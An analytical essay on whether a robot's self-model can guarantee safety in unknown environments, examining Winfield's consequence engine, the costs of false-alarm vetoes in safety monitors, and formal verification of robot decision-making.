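# Can a robot's model of itself guarantee safety in unknown environments?

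## The claim, its origin and its terms

A robot that shares a building with people has to avoid hurting them, including in situations its designers never foresaw. One proposal is to give the robot a self-model, an internal representation of its own body, dynamics, sensors or controller, which it uses to predict what its actions will do. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, said in a lecture for the European project AWARE that he strongly suspected that self-awareness through internal models "might prove to be the only way to guarantee safety" in unknown and unpredictable environments. AWARE set out to give researchers on self-awareness in computing systems a common forum, according to *Coordinating Communities, Plans and Actions in FET Proactive Initiatives* in the EU's research database CORDIS.

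Winfield has also put the claim more cautiously. In a book chapter, *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield (2014) argued that autonomous robots that act safely and ethically "may not be achievable at all" without some mechanism for self-awareness. That sentence does not mention a guarantee. The end of the chapter drops the "may" and says that designing safer robots for unpredictable environments "requires" self-awareness. A year later, in lecture slides on verification titled *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, Winfield (2015) wrote only that a robot which simulates itself and others in real time "moves us toward safer" systems. Evidence for the weakest of these claims does little to support the strongest.

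### Three claims in one sentence

The mildest claim is that a robot with a self-model harms people less often than the same robot without one. Experiments can settle this for a given robot in a given place by running it many times with the self-model on and many times with it off, then counting the collisions. The result depends heavily on what the comparison robot does instead. In the corridor experiment that Winfield describes in his slides, internal modelling was compared with simple obstacle avoidance, so fewer collisions with internal modelling would show only that it works better than that method.

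A bolder claim is that self-models are necessary. No number of successful self-modelling robots can establish this, because their success is compatible with some other design doing just as well. A single robot with no self-model and a sound guarantee for the same environment would refute it. Positive support has to come from an argument, ideally a theorem, that any controller good enough for the job must contain a model of itself. Two ambiguities make the claim slippery:

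- Necessary for what? The 2014 sentence is about whether safe robots are achievable, and the lecture sentence is about whether anyone can guarantee their safety. A robot could go its whole working life without hurting anyone and still come with no guarantee.
- How little counts as a self-model? If one stored number for the braking distance is enough, nearly every mobile robot has a self-model already and the claim is close to trivial. If it takes a full simulation of the robot, the claim is interesting and much easier to refute.

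The remaining claim is that self-models are enough for a guarantee. "The only way to guarantee safety" suggests this as well as necessity, since a way to guarantee safety is presumably a way that works. To support the claim, someone would have to produce a guarantee that covers the model's own errors. One injury in circumstances the guarantee was supposed to cover would refute the claim. Winfield does not defend it in the chapter. He writes that a safety system is "worthless unless it can be formally shown to be safe", but concedes that full validation of the whole robot might not be possible. He is confident, however, that the robot would be "demonstrably safer" than one without the mechanism, which is the mildest claim.

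Necessity and sufficiency are independent. Working brakes are necessary for a safe delivery robot, but they are not sufficient. A self-model could also be sufficient to guarantee safety in some environment without being necessary, because a fence would guarantee it too.

### Models of the self and of the world

A wheeled robot might carry medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards along a corridor it shares with porters, patients and parked trolleys.

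A robot's internal model is a representation of its body, its surroundings or both, which it uses to predict what will happen. Engineers have long built internal models into control systems, but these are usually sets of differential equations for the controlled machine, in which the environment appears only as a disturbance. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*, a 2014 post for the robotics site Robohub, Winfield excludes models of that kind and uses the term for an onboard simulator that models both the robot and the things and people around it.

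The self-model is the part of the internal model that represents the robot. Suppose the robot travels at 1.2 metres per second and its self-model contains a braking deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so the robot predicts that it will stop in 0.9 metres, 10 centimetres short of a trolley 1 metre ahead. But if a full load of saline bags has cut the real deceleration to 0.6, the robot needs 1.2 metres and hits the trolley. The reality gap is roboticists' term for the difference between what a simulation predicts and what the physical robot does.

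The world model predicts how the environment changes, including in response to what the robot does. Engineers can build it by hand or have the robot learn it from data. In the corridor, it represents the walls, the trolley and the porter, and predicts where the porter will be in three seconds. An accurate self-model does not make up for a bad world model. Even if the self-model predicts the robot's stopping distance to the centimetre, the robot may still collide with the porter because the world model predicted that she would walk straight on, but she turned.

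A robot can have a model of itself without a model of its surroundings. Winfield mentions a four-legged robot by Bongard and colleagues that modelled only its own body and used the model to recover from physical damage. His own proposal, a consequence engine, needs both models. It simulates each possible next action and marks the unsafe ones before the robot acts. A consequence engine is one kind of safety filter, which is any component that checks a proposed action and blocks or replaces it if it looks unsafe. The fallback is what the robot does instead, such as braking to a stop.

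### Self-awareness without consciousness

Winfield uses "self-awareness" without implying an inner life. In an earlier Robohub post, *Robot know thyself* (2012), he calls a system minimally self-aware if it can monitor some internal property and react appropriately when that property changes. A robot that recharges when it detects a low battery meets this definition, as would many household appliances. He then describes a higher level, the one the safety conjecture concerns, at which the robot continuously updates a model of itself and runs that model inside a simulation of its surroundings to try out actions before taking them.

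Winfield is equally unimpressed by the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its own reflection. An engineer could fit a robot with a camera and image-matching software that lights a lamp whenever the robot's own image appears, but would learn nothing about self-awareness. The robot in the 2014 chapter would fail the mirror test, and Winfield says it would have no sentience and no capacity to reflect on itself. He still thinks it can be called self-aware, because the model supplies the "self" and the "awareness" lies in how the robot uses it. The robot has to respond sensibly to new situations that nobody programmed in advance, based on its own assessment of consequences.

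The term "self-aware" in Winfield's conjecture can be replaced with "equipped with a self-model that it uses to choose actions" without weakening the argument, so disputes over the term have very little bearing on safety. Whether such a machine could be conscious is a separate question.

### What "unknown" and "guarantee" mean

An environment can be unknown in at least three ways, and the hospital robot may meet all of them in one morning.

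- It can be unmapped. The hospital has opened a new wing and the robot has no floor plan for it.
- It can contain actors whose behaviour nobody can predict. A child runs out of a side room.
- It can depart from what the designers assumed. Someone has just polished the floor, and the tyres have half the grip that the engineers allowed for.

Winfield appeals to all three. He writes of "unknown" environments, glosses "unpredictable" as "human", and hopes for safe action even in scenarios that the designers did not anticipate. But he says this requires that the robot can perceive the hazard and that its internal model can test what happens when the robot interacts with it. He adds in a footnote that the robot starts with some knowledge, since its physics engine lets it predict the outcome of physical interactions. A new wing meets these conditions fairly well, but the polished floor meets them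 badly because the robot may have no way to sense the loss of grip before it brakes. Until then, its simulation will keep using the old friction value.

Learned models have a problem similar to that of the polished floor. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data they used to train or calibrate the model. If the robot learned to predict how pedestrians move from recordings of walking adults, a patient shuffling backwards with a drip stand may well be out-of-distribution.

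"Guarantee" also needs pinning down, since people offer quite different things as grounds for calling a robot safe.

- A proof under stated assumptions: if the floor gives at least a certain grip, the sensors detect everyone within six metres, and nobody moves faster than two metres per second, then the robot will be at rest before it touches anyone.
- A statistical bound: if the robot has made 3,000 deliveries without touching anyone, and each was an independent sample of the conditions it will go on meeting, then with 95% confidence the chance of contact on any one delivery is below about one in 1,000.
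- Test evidence: the robot worked on the ward for a month and hit nobody.

Only the proof and the statistical bound are guarantees, and each holds only when its conditions are met. The proof assumes that the sensors detect the child from the side room before she comes within a certain distance. If she first appears two metres away, well inside that distance, the proof no longer applies. The month of deliveries on the ward is evidence, and may be all that a hospital manager wants, but it provides a bound only once someone has specified how those deliveries relate to future ones.

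Both kinds of guarantee also need a specification, a precise statement of what counts as safe or harmful. "Never touches a person" is a poor specification for the corridor, because a person can walk into a robot that is standing still. "Is at rest whenever it touches a person" is better, although it permits the robot to park across a fire exit. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, satisfies its specification. In model checking, a common form, a computer explores every possible execution of a program or finite model. Winfield distinguishes formal verification, which checks whether the design is correct, from validation, which checks whether the robot is safe in use. He doubts that anyone can complete validation of the whole robot.

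### Where the idea came from

The idea that an internal model makes its owner safer predates robotics. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thinking works by modelling. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea but combine oscillations as the tide does. Craik wrote that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of the world "and of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives in its head and so meet emergencies in a "fuller, safer, and more competent manner". In the same chapter, he observed that any working model is an analogy and so must break down somewhere.

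Winfield quotes John Holland's version of the idea. Holland, a computer scientist who studied adaptive systems, said that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the consequences of its actions "without actually committing itself to those actions". The retrospective *Adaptive Computation* (2016) describes internal models and prediction as a recurring theme of his work.

Winfield used a scheme from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to place such a robot among other adaptive creatures. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, describes a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". He went on to develop the idea in two books, according to Godfrey-Smith (2018) in *Towers and Trees*. Darwinian creatures, on the lowest level, adapt only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, also learn by trial and error, which works as long as an early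 error does not kill them. Popperian creatures first try actions out internally and discard the bad ones, which lets hypotheses, in Karl Popper's phrase, "die in our stead". Winfield's robot is meant to be an artificial Popperian creature.

Dennett also argues that creatures built on narrow, special-purpose routines can do very well as long as their surroundings are regular. Beavers build excellent dams, but they also plaster mud over a loudspeaker that plays the sound of running water. Such a design relies on the environment staying as it was. As unpredictability grows, Dennett thinks it becomes better to give the creature broad knowledge and let it improvise. This is close to Winfield's reason for wanting models in unpredictable places. But Dennett asks only that the inner test favour the right action "more often than not", which is far short of a guarantee. Craik likewise says only "safer",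 so both writers support the weaker claim that models help.

The closest precursor to Winfield's proposal came from Owen Holland and Rod Goodman, engineers who wanted to build a conscious machine, as they say at the start of *Robots with internal models: A route to machine consciousness?* (2003). In a talk, *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*, they proposed putting a simple robot into steadily harder environments and giving it more and more power to build and use models. The key stage would come when the robot's world model split into two linked models, one of the world and one of the robot itself, and they speculated that the self-model would turn out to be conscious. A later paper, *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness*, returns to Craik's sentence and argues that the best way to represent an agent's possible actions may be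 to let a model of the agent interact with a model of reality. Winfield kept the pairing of self-model and world model but applied it to safety, and subtitled his chapter "A Route to Self-Aware and Hence Safer Robots".

### Five positions

Winfield's is one of five positions on how to make a robot safe in an environment that nobody fully knows.

- Self-simulation: the robot should simulate itself and its surroundings before it acts, and rule out the actions that end badly.
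- Verified decisions: engineers should prove that the robot always chooses correctly given what it believes, and should not try to prove what will then happen in the world.
- A small proven safety layer: engineers can leave the complicated controller unproven, provided that they enclose it in a simple component that they have proved and that can override it.
- Statistical bounds: engineers should sample the robot's behaviour under stated conditions and calculate an upper limit on how often it will fail.
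- Proofs relative to a world model: engineers should write down a mathematical model of the world and a specification of harm, and prove that the system meets the specification in every case that the model allows.

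## The case that a robot must simulate itself to be safe

Engineers usually make a robot safe by listing everything that could go wrong, which is called a hazard analysis, and building in a protection against each item. Before his 2014 chapter, Winfield had helped develop a system that took safety constraints from this analysis and stopped the robot's control software from breaking them. Such a system is built to protect only against the hazards on the list, and nobody can write a complete list for a robot that works among people. Winfield instead proposes that the robot look for hazards itself while it works.

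He makes the argument in pieces across the chapter. Put together, it comes to roughly this:

1. Designers cannot list every hazard of an open environment in advance.
2. A robot that simulates itself in the surroundings it currently perceives can assess hazards that nobody listed.
3. A robot without this kind of foresight cannot choose the safest action.
4. So a robot in an open environment must simulate itself to be safe.

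Few engineers would dispute that the list of hazards is always incomplete. The argument's original idea is that simulation gets round this problem. A robot can avoid a linen trolley even if nobody anticipated one, because a physics simulator can represent the trolley as a solid object of a certain size in a certain place and work out what would happen if the robot drove into it.

The designers still have to list the kinds of harm. In the simplest version of Winfield's design, the simulator reports only whether there is a collision. It would miss the harm if the robot cut in front of a patient with a walking frame and she stumbled and fell without the robot touching her. In his 2014 post for Robohub, Winfield says that what counts as a "bad" consequence depends on what the robot is for, and that it might simply mean whatever a standard such as ISO 13482 forbids. A list of harms is much shorter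 than a list of hazards, which is a real gain, but it still has to be right.

The premise that a robot without foresight cannot choose the safest action has the least support. Winfield supports it with two worked examples in which the simulation identifies the right action, but successful examples cannot show that a self-model is necessary. A robot can also act safely without choosing the safest action, for example by always taking the second safest of ten harmless ones.

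### From sensor readings to a list of safe actions

The robot in the chapter has an ordinary controller, which could run it unaided, and a consequence engine working alongside. One cycle of the engine goes like this:

1. An object tracker-localiser works out where the robot is relative to the objects around it, and the speed and direction of anything that moves.
2. A simulator uses these data to set up a copy of the scene. Its world model contains the terrain, the walls, the holes and the other actors. Its self-model contains the robot's body, sensors and motors.
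3. The real controller supplies the robot's possible next actions, and a copy of that controller drives the simulated robot.
4. The simulator runs one action for a fixed stretch of simulated time, records how things ended, resets the scene and runs the next action.
5. A consequence evaluator applies its rules to the recorded outcomes. The rule might be that every collision is unsafe.
6. When the simulator has been through all the actions, the evaluator sends the list of safe ones to the real controller, which chooses whichever best serves the robot's task.

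The simulation includes a copy of the robot's controller so that the simulated robot reacts as the real one would. If the real robot would swerve by reflex half a second into a move, the simulated one does too, so the prediction covers the whole manoeuvre instead of just its first instant.

The engine only removes options, and Winfield compares it to a governor, the device that limits a machine's speed. His claim that the engine can do no harm depends heavily on this restriction, which he later relaxed. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes an engine that may also recommend new actions to the robot, for instance to prevent an accident.

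Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) implemented the design on e-pucks, which are small wheeled research robots, and presented it as a proof of principle in *Towards an ethical robot*. According to the Robohub post, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions every half second and looked about 70 centimetres ahead for each. The simulator ran on a laptop connected to the robot over a wireless network.

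In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Winfield and Vanderelst apply internal simulation to robot ethics too, and contrast it with frameworks that verify logical statements. In *Towards robots with common sense*, Winfield says that tests on real robots have demonstrated "enhanced safety" from self-models.

### The wall and the hole

In Winfield's first example, a robot approaches two hazards, a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead. The simulator tries each of the robot's four possible next actions.

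| Action | Simulated movement | What happens in the simulation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 5 cm | Robot hits the wall | Unsafe |
| Straight ahead | 10 cm | Robot falls into the hole | Unsafe |
| Ahead right | 20 cm | No collision | Safe |
| Stand still | 0 cm | No collision | Safe |

The evaluator needs no special rule about holes, because the simulated robot falls and hits the bottom, which registers as a collision like any other. The evaluator therefore returns two actions, ahead right and stand still. The controller picks ahead right, because standing still gets the robot no closer to its destination.

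The example shows how one general test can cover two different hazards. It gives weaker support to the premise about foresight, because a robot with a sensor pointed at the floor and a rule against driving over a drop would also have turned right.

In a second example, a person is walking towards the hole, and the evaluator now gives a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal) to both the robot and the person. If the robot goes left or stands still, it scores 0 and she scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in and score 10. If it goes right, it bumps into her at low speed before she reaches the edge, and both score 4. Winfield adds a rule that if the robot's choice affects the person's safety, the evaluator returns the actions that are least dangerous for her, even if they are dangerous for the robot. Under this rule, the robot goes right and deliberately bumps into her.

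### What the simulation needs

All of this depends on the simulation being right about the things that matter. Winfield names three ways in which it can go wrong.

**The robot may not perceive the hazard.** If the tracker misses a glass door, the simulated corridor has no door in it, and the simulation predicts that every action through the doorway is safe. Winfield replies that no robot, animal or human can perceive perfectly, so this is not an objection to internal modelling in particular. That is a fair reply when comparing the safety of two robots, but it doesn't support a guarantee, because a missed hazard can still hurt people even if a rival design would also have missed it.

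**The simulation may not be faithful enough.** Even if the tracker puts an object in the right place, the simulated robot may not sense it, or may pass straight through it. A more faithful simulation runs more slowly. Winfield cites the humanoid ECCE-Robot, whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on workstation-grade hardware. At that rate, simulating the next three seconds takes 12 seconds for one action and 48 seconds for four. He suggests a simulator that adjusts its fidelity to the hazard the robot perceives, but calls building one a substantial research challenge.

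**The simulation may not look far enough ahead.** The e-puck's simulation range of 70 centimetres would be too short for the hospital robot of the previous section, which travels at 1.2 metres per second and needs 0.9 metres to stop. With a half-second cycle, the robot could travel another 0.6 metres before the simulation produced a result, so it would have to simulate at least 1.5 metres ahead.

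Fidelity, look-ahead and the number of actions all compete for the same computing time. To save some of it, Winfield proposes that the robot run the simulation only when its sensors detect a potential hazard, such as a nearby object starting to move. The robot could also slow down then to give the simulation longer to finish. But nothing moves in the wall-and-hole example, so a robot that waited for movement would never start the simulation.

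It is also hard to prove that the whole system is safe, because a robot's behaviour arises from its interaction with its surroundings and so will be unpredictable in an unpredictable place. Winfield raises this objection himself and hopes only for partial validation. He gives two reasons for that hope. First, the engine is deterministic, so the same inputs, fidelity and timing always give the same outputs, and engineers may be able to check it formally, for instance by model checking. Second, he argues that the engine cannot make the robot any worse.

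### Whether a veto can do harm

Winfield writes that a robot with the engine "cannot be less safe" than the same robot without it. If this is true, it would be very useful, because engineers who have shown that a robot's controller is safe could add an unproven simulator without undermining that result.

He supports the claim by going through the two mistakes that the engine can make:

- It may reject a safe action. The robot then has fewer options and acts more cautiously than it needs to.
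- It may pass an unsafe action. If the controller picks that action the robot does something unsafe, but the robot without the engine would have done the same.

Both points are right when each mistake occurs alone, provided that the robot can always fall back on something harmless. But the mistakes can cause harm when they occur together. Suppose that the tracker places the hole 20 centimetres to the right of where it really is. In the simulation, the robot falls in when it turns right and gets past safely when it drives straight on, so the engine rejects the right turn and allows the robot to go straight ahead. A controller that would have turned right now takes the best remaining option and drives into the hole. Without the engine, the same robot would have turned right and avoided it.

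Winfield describes a milder case from his laboratory, in which two robots, each with a consequence engine, approached head-on in five runs. In four they passed without trouble. In the fifth, each robot predicted that the other would keep going straight, and both turned towards each other at the same moment, like two people in a corridor. They recovered and passed safely. With no comparison runs, the episode is little evidence of how often an engine makes things worse, but it does show that a wrong prediction can turn a robot towards the thing it is trying to avoid.

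Medicine provides harder evidence. *KnowSafe* (2023) compares safety systems for an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically, on 11,095 simulated runs in which nothing was going wrong. A safety system built on a single machine-learning model intervened in 96.9% of those runs and created new hazards in 21.3%. The paper's own design intervened in 5.4% and created no new hazards. A rule-based system gave twice as many false alarms as one of the machine-learning systems but caused few new hazards, because its corrections were mild. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends heavily on how the system responds to it.

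An engine that is allowed to recommend actions is even more vulnerable, and so is the ethical rule in Winfield's second example. If the woman has seen the hole and is about to stop, the robot runs into her for no reason, which it would never have done without the engine. Such an engine does more than narrow the controller's choice, so the argument for "cannot be less safe" does not cover it, even on its own terms.

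Whether a given engine helps should therefore be measured. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring safety gain, which compares a system's safety with and without its monitor. The gain is negative if the monitor's interventions cause more harm than they prevent.

### Good controllers have more to lose

A small calculation shows when to expect this. The numbers are invented for the purpose and do not come from any robot.

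Let p be the probability that the controller's first choice is unsafe. The engine wrongly vetoes 10% of safe actions and misses 20% of unsafe ones. After a veto, the controller offers its second choice, which is unsafe 30% of the time. If the engine vetoes that too, the robot stops, which is always safe. The 30% figure is not unreasonably high, since if the engine vetoed "ahead right" in the wall-and-hole example, two of the three remaining actions would be unsafe.

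There are two routes to failure:

- The first choice is unsafe. Either the engine misses it (0.2), or the engine catches it (0.8) and then passes an unsafe second choice (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). Together that is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.248.
- The first choice is safe. The engine vetoes it anyway (0.1) and then passes an unsafe second choice (0.06), which gives 0.006.

The failure rate with the engine is therefore 0.248p + 0.006(1 − p).

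If a poor controller's first choice is unsafe 2% of the time, the engine lowers its failure rate to about 1.1%. But if a good controller's first choice is unsafe only 0.2% of the time, the engine more than triples its failure rate, to about 0.65%. The engine reduces failures only when the controller's first choice is unsafe more than about 0.8% of the time.

In 100,000 decisions, the good controller makes 200 unsafe first choices, and the engine cuts the failures from these to about 50. But it also vetoes 9,980 of the 99,800 safe first choices, and about 600 of those vetoes lead to an unsafe second choice that the engine passes. The engine therefore prevents about 150 failures and causes about 600. With everything else unchanged, it would reduce this controller's failures only if it wrongly vetoed fewer than about 2.5% of safe actions.

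Winfield offers his claim as reassurance about controllers that engineers have already shown to be safe, but those are the controllers the engine is most likely to make worse.

The calculation also makes the engine look better than it is, because it treats the engine's mistakes as independent. One error, the misplaced hole, caused both a wrong veto and a miss. If every wrong veto came with a matching miss, the 0.006 would become 0.03, the good controller would fail about 3% of the time, and even the poor controller would do worse with the engine than without it.

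Experiments on robot arms show the same pattern. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that watch a simulated arm and raise an alarm when it seems about to fail its task. A learned policy controlled the arm, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They saved the state of the simulation and replayed it from the same moment to compare what happened with and without an intervention. One of the two main policies failed 13.7% of its tasks. For one of the monitors on that policy, stopping and restarting did more good than harm only if false alarms stayed below 1.01% of successful attempts, and the actual rate was 7.25%. Even for a detector that spotted every failure immediately, the limit would have been about 3%.

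None of the four kinds of monitor was shown to do better than never intervening on the two main policies. On deliberately weakened policies, one monitor did better in three of six evaluations, with the largest gain where the policy failed 34% of the time. The monitors did not simulate the robot as Winfield's engine does, and the study counted lost time and restarts, not injuries. The problem of false alarms still applies to such an engine, because a larger share of alarms is false when failures are rarer.

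Improving the controller can also make the monitor less effective. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a neural network as its driver and a separate monitor that used laser range-finding to trigger emergency braking. They replayed each crash with the monitor switched on to see whether the monitor would have prevented it. As the network trained further, the share of crashes that the monitor prevented sometimes fell, because the remaining crashes were of kinds it could not handle. A round of training could even make the driver safer but the car as a whole less safe. Winfield expected that adding learning to his robot would not compromise its safety and might improve it. The car simulation gives a reason to doubt this, at least when the controller learns but the engine that checks its actions stays fixed.

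### Stopping at once, or scoring the risk

The best defense of Winfield's position is to have the robot stop at once after a veto. In the calculation, wrong vetoes did damage only because the controller then tried its second choice. If stopping is always safe, the failure rate becomes 0.2p, which is lower than p for every controller, and a wrong veto only makes the robot too cautious. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a monitor that warns on every input keeps the system safe but makes it perform badly.

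The stop then has to carry the whole argument. These are the failure rates for the two controllers with different fallbacks:

| | Poor controller | Good controller |
|---|---|---|
| No engine | 2% | 0.2% |
| Engine, then second choice, then stop | 1.1% | 0.65% |
| Engine, then a stop that never does harm | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Engine, then a stop that does harm 5% of the time | 0.97% | 0.55% |

If stopping does harm one time in twenty, the good controller fails nearly three times as often with the engine as without it, because most of the engine's vetoes are mistakes. In 100,000 decisions, the engine vetoed about 10,140 of the controller's first choices, of which only 160 (1.6%) were unsafe. Stopping therefore makes sense only if it does harm less than 1.6% of the time. For the poor controller, the threshold is 14%.

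Someone therefore has to test the stop on the floors, with the loads and in the traffic the robot will meet. Terrosi and colleagues point out that hard braking can get a car hit from behind, and that this has happened often in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. The fallback also needs testing with the particular controller the robot uses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a scripted recovery in which the arm freezes, lets go of anything it is holding, and draws back. With this recovery, the number of failed attempts that were at some point still recoverable rose from 14 to 33 out of 66 for one policy. For a weakened version of the same policy, it fell from 51 to 41 out of 87.

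An engine that runs twice a second and vetoes about 10% of proposed actions would also stop the robot about every five seconds, if its errors were spread evenly, and a hospital might soon stop using such a robot. Real monitors show milder versions of this trade-off between safety and performance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports on monitors for a camera-based aircraft landing system. With all the monitors switched on, they correctly rejected about half of the sources of machine-learning error, at an availability cost of about 0.3, a measure of how much performance the system gives up. The task is quite different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that assuming an engine catches 80% of unsafe actions is not pessimistic.

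The other repair is to replace the veto with a graded score. Winfield introduces scores partly for situations where every action is unsafe and the robot has to take the least bad one. In his 2012 Robohub post, the robot already chooses the action "most likely to be the safest", which is a ranking rather than a veto. With scores, a safe action that looks slightly risky can still rank above an alternative that looks much worse, which prevents many of the harmful switches.

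This works only if the scores rank the actions correctly. If the tracker misplaces the hole, turning right scores 10, driving straight ahead scores 0, and the robot falls in just as before. Winfield's scale also combines how bad an outcome is and how likely it is into one number. A bump that is certain to happen and a small chance of a fatal fall might both score 4, and it is not clear that a robot should treat them alike.

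Even well-ordered scores omit relevant evidence, namely that the controller chose the action. When the engine flags the good controller's first choice as unsafe, the chance that it really is unsafe is 1.6%, while switching to the second choice fails 6% of the time, so the robot should ignore the warning. With the poor controller, the chance is 14%, and the robot should act on the warning. The engine's output is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the robot would need to know how often its controller is wrong in its current kind of environment, and nobody has measured that in an unknown one.

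## The case for verifying the robot's decisions rather than their outcomes

A consequence engine relies on its predictions, and nobody can prove that predictions about an unknown environment will come true. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, computer scientists then at the University of Liverpool, accept this. In *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), they and Webster propose verifying instead that the program that makes a robot's decisions never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. If the robot still hurts someone, the cause will be a mistaken belief, because the proof rules out a decision to go ahead despite having the right information.

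Part of the argument is that decisions are easier to verify than outcomes. To prove that a hospital robot never hits anyone, engineers would need a model of the floor, the motors and the porters, and the model would be wrong somewhere. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) point out in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that the assumptions in such a model end up deep inside it, where its users and even its builders may not notice them. A proof about decisions needs only the decision-making program. Engineers can then write down assumptions about the world one at a time and derive stronger conclusions from them.

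In one example, Fisher and colleagues consider a robot that searches collapsed buildings for earthquake survivors. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may still leave behind a person whom its sensors missed under the rubble, but they say this would not make the system incorrect. If engineers assume that the sensors detect everyone and that the motors work, they can also prove that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty, and anyone who doubts this can test those assumptions.

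The group also wants to judge the program roughly as we judge people. If someone considers all the information they have and competently makes the safest choice they can see, we say they behaved safely, even if it turns out badly.

### Reading the formula

The usual safety property in formal verification is □¬bad, or "nothing bad ever happens". Dennis and colleagues replace it with a property of the robot's beliefs:

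□ B ¬bad

- □ means "at all future moments".
- B means "the agent believes that", where the agent is the decision-making program. A belief is an entry in the program's store of information about itself, its surroundings and other agents, and it may be false.
- ¬ means "not".
- "bad" stands for whatever the specification forbids, such as touching a person while moving.

Read literally, the formula □B¬bad requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. The paper's explanation, that the agent "never believes that something bad happens", describes a weaker requirement, □¬B bad, with the "not" outside the belief. Even an agent with no beliefs at all would satisfy it. Suppose the hospital robot comes to a doorway and has no belief about whether anything is in it. The robot satisfies □¬B bad because it does not believe that anything is wrong, but it fails □B¬bad, which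 requires a positive belief that all is well.

The group's verification tool accepts only simple statements after the belief operator B, so □¬B bad is the version it can check directly. An engineer who wants the stronger version has to give the agent an extra belief, such as "the way is clear", and require that belief instead.

Neither version mentions choice. If a patient faints and falls in front of the robot, the robot comes to believe that something bad has happened and violates both formulas, although it did nothing wrong. A rule in the 2013 article is closer to "never deliberately chooses":

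B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

Here φ is any goal, ⇒ means "if … then", ◊ means "at some future moment", and I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving a goal will eventually lead to something bad, it does not adopt that goal. For example, a robot that expects a collision if it cuts through the dayroom will not set out to take that route.

### Checking the program itself

Many verification methods check a simplified description of a program, which may differ from the program that runs on the robot. The Liverpool group checks the program. They write it as a set of rules in a language called Gwendolen, in which each rule states what to do given certain goals and beliefs. The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), then works as follows:

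1. The engineers list every perception that can reach the agent. These are rarely exact sensor readings. Usually they are yes-or-no alerts, for instance that an obstacle has come within a set distance.
2. AJPF runs the agent on a modified version of Java that can return to an earlier point in a run. Wherever a perception might or might not arrive, AJPF explores both possibilities.
3. In each state it looks up the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions and compares them with the formula.
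4. If a run violates the formula, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample. If no run does, the formula holds for every sequence of perceptions on the list.

Because AJPF tries every combination of perceptions, including physically impossible ones, the result does not depend on how the world behaves. Trying them all takes a lot of computation, since ten yes-or-no perceptions can arrive in 1,024 combinations at every step. Fisher told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, that the intention was to keep the agent as small as possible, since verifying a very large one would probably be infeasible. He hoped that 1,000 logical rules, or even 100, could replace a network with 100,000 nodes.

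The method finds real mistakes. Fisher and colleagues describe a program for a satellite that has to return to its path after a leaking fuel line pushes it off. They tried to prove that, under suitable conditions, the satellite would always get back, but the proof failed. One of the bugs responsible appeared when the satellite received an order to go somewhere else while it was still recovering, and it tried to move to two places at once.

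### Two robots heading for a hole

The group had a consequence engine to verify from the 2014 e-puck experiments, in which Winfield and colleagues gave one robot the engine and a rule that put the safety of humans ahead of its own. Other e-pucks stood in for the humans. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. An external tracking system gave the first robot the positions of the hole and the other robots, so the experiments did not test whether it could perceive them itself.

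A "human" drove straight at the hole, which it could not detect, but it swerved whenever its sensors picked up an obstacle, so the rescuer could save it by getting in its way. The engine predicted that the "human" would continue in a straight line. This was not quite accurate, but the engine made a new prediction from the latest positions twice a second, and the errors shrank as the robots approached each other.

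When the rescuer was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. With one "human" present, it diverted the "human" every time. The team then added a second "human" at the same starting distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved only one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

The robot had enough time to save one "human", but 14 times it saved neither. Winfield found from the videos that this happened because the robot "dithers". It started towards one "human", detected the danger to the other, turned round, and reached neither in time. Its successes were largely due to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes flagged one "human" early enough for the rescuer to get there. The team could have added a tie-breaking rule, but left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than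 engineering grounds. A coin toss would probably have done better if the robot had stuck to the result.

### The same rescue on a grid

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) rebuilds this scenario so that AJPF can check it. A model checker needs a finite number of states, so the paper replaces the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

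They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because the robot moves in straight lines and humans sometimes fall when the hole lies between them and the robot. They then proved the narrower claim that whenever the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in.

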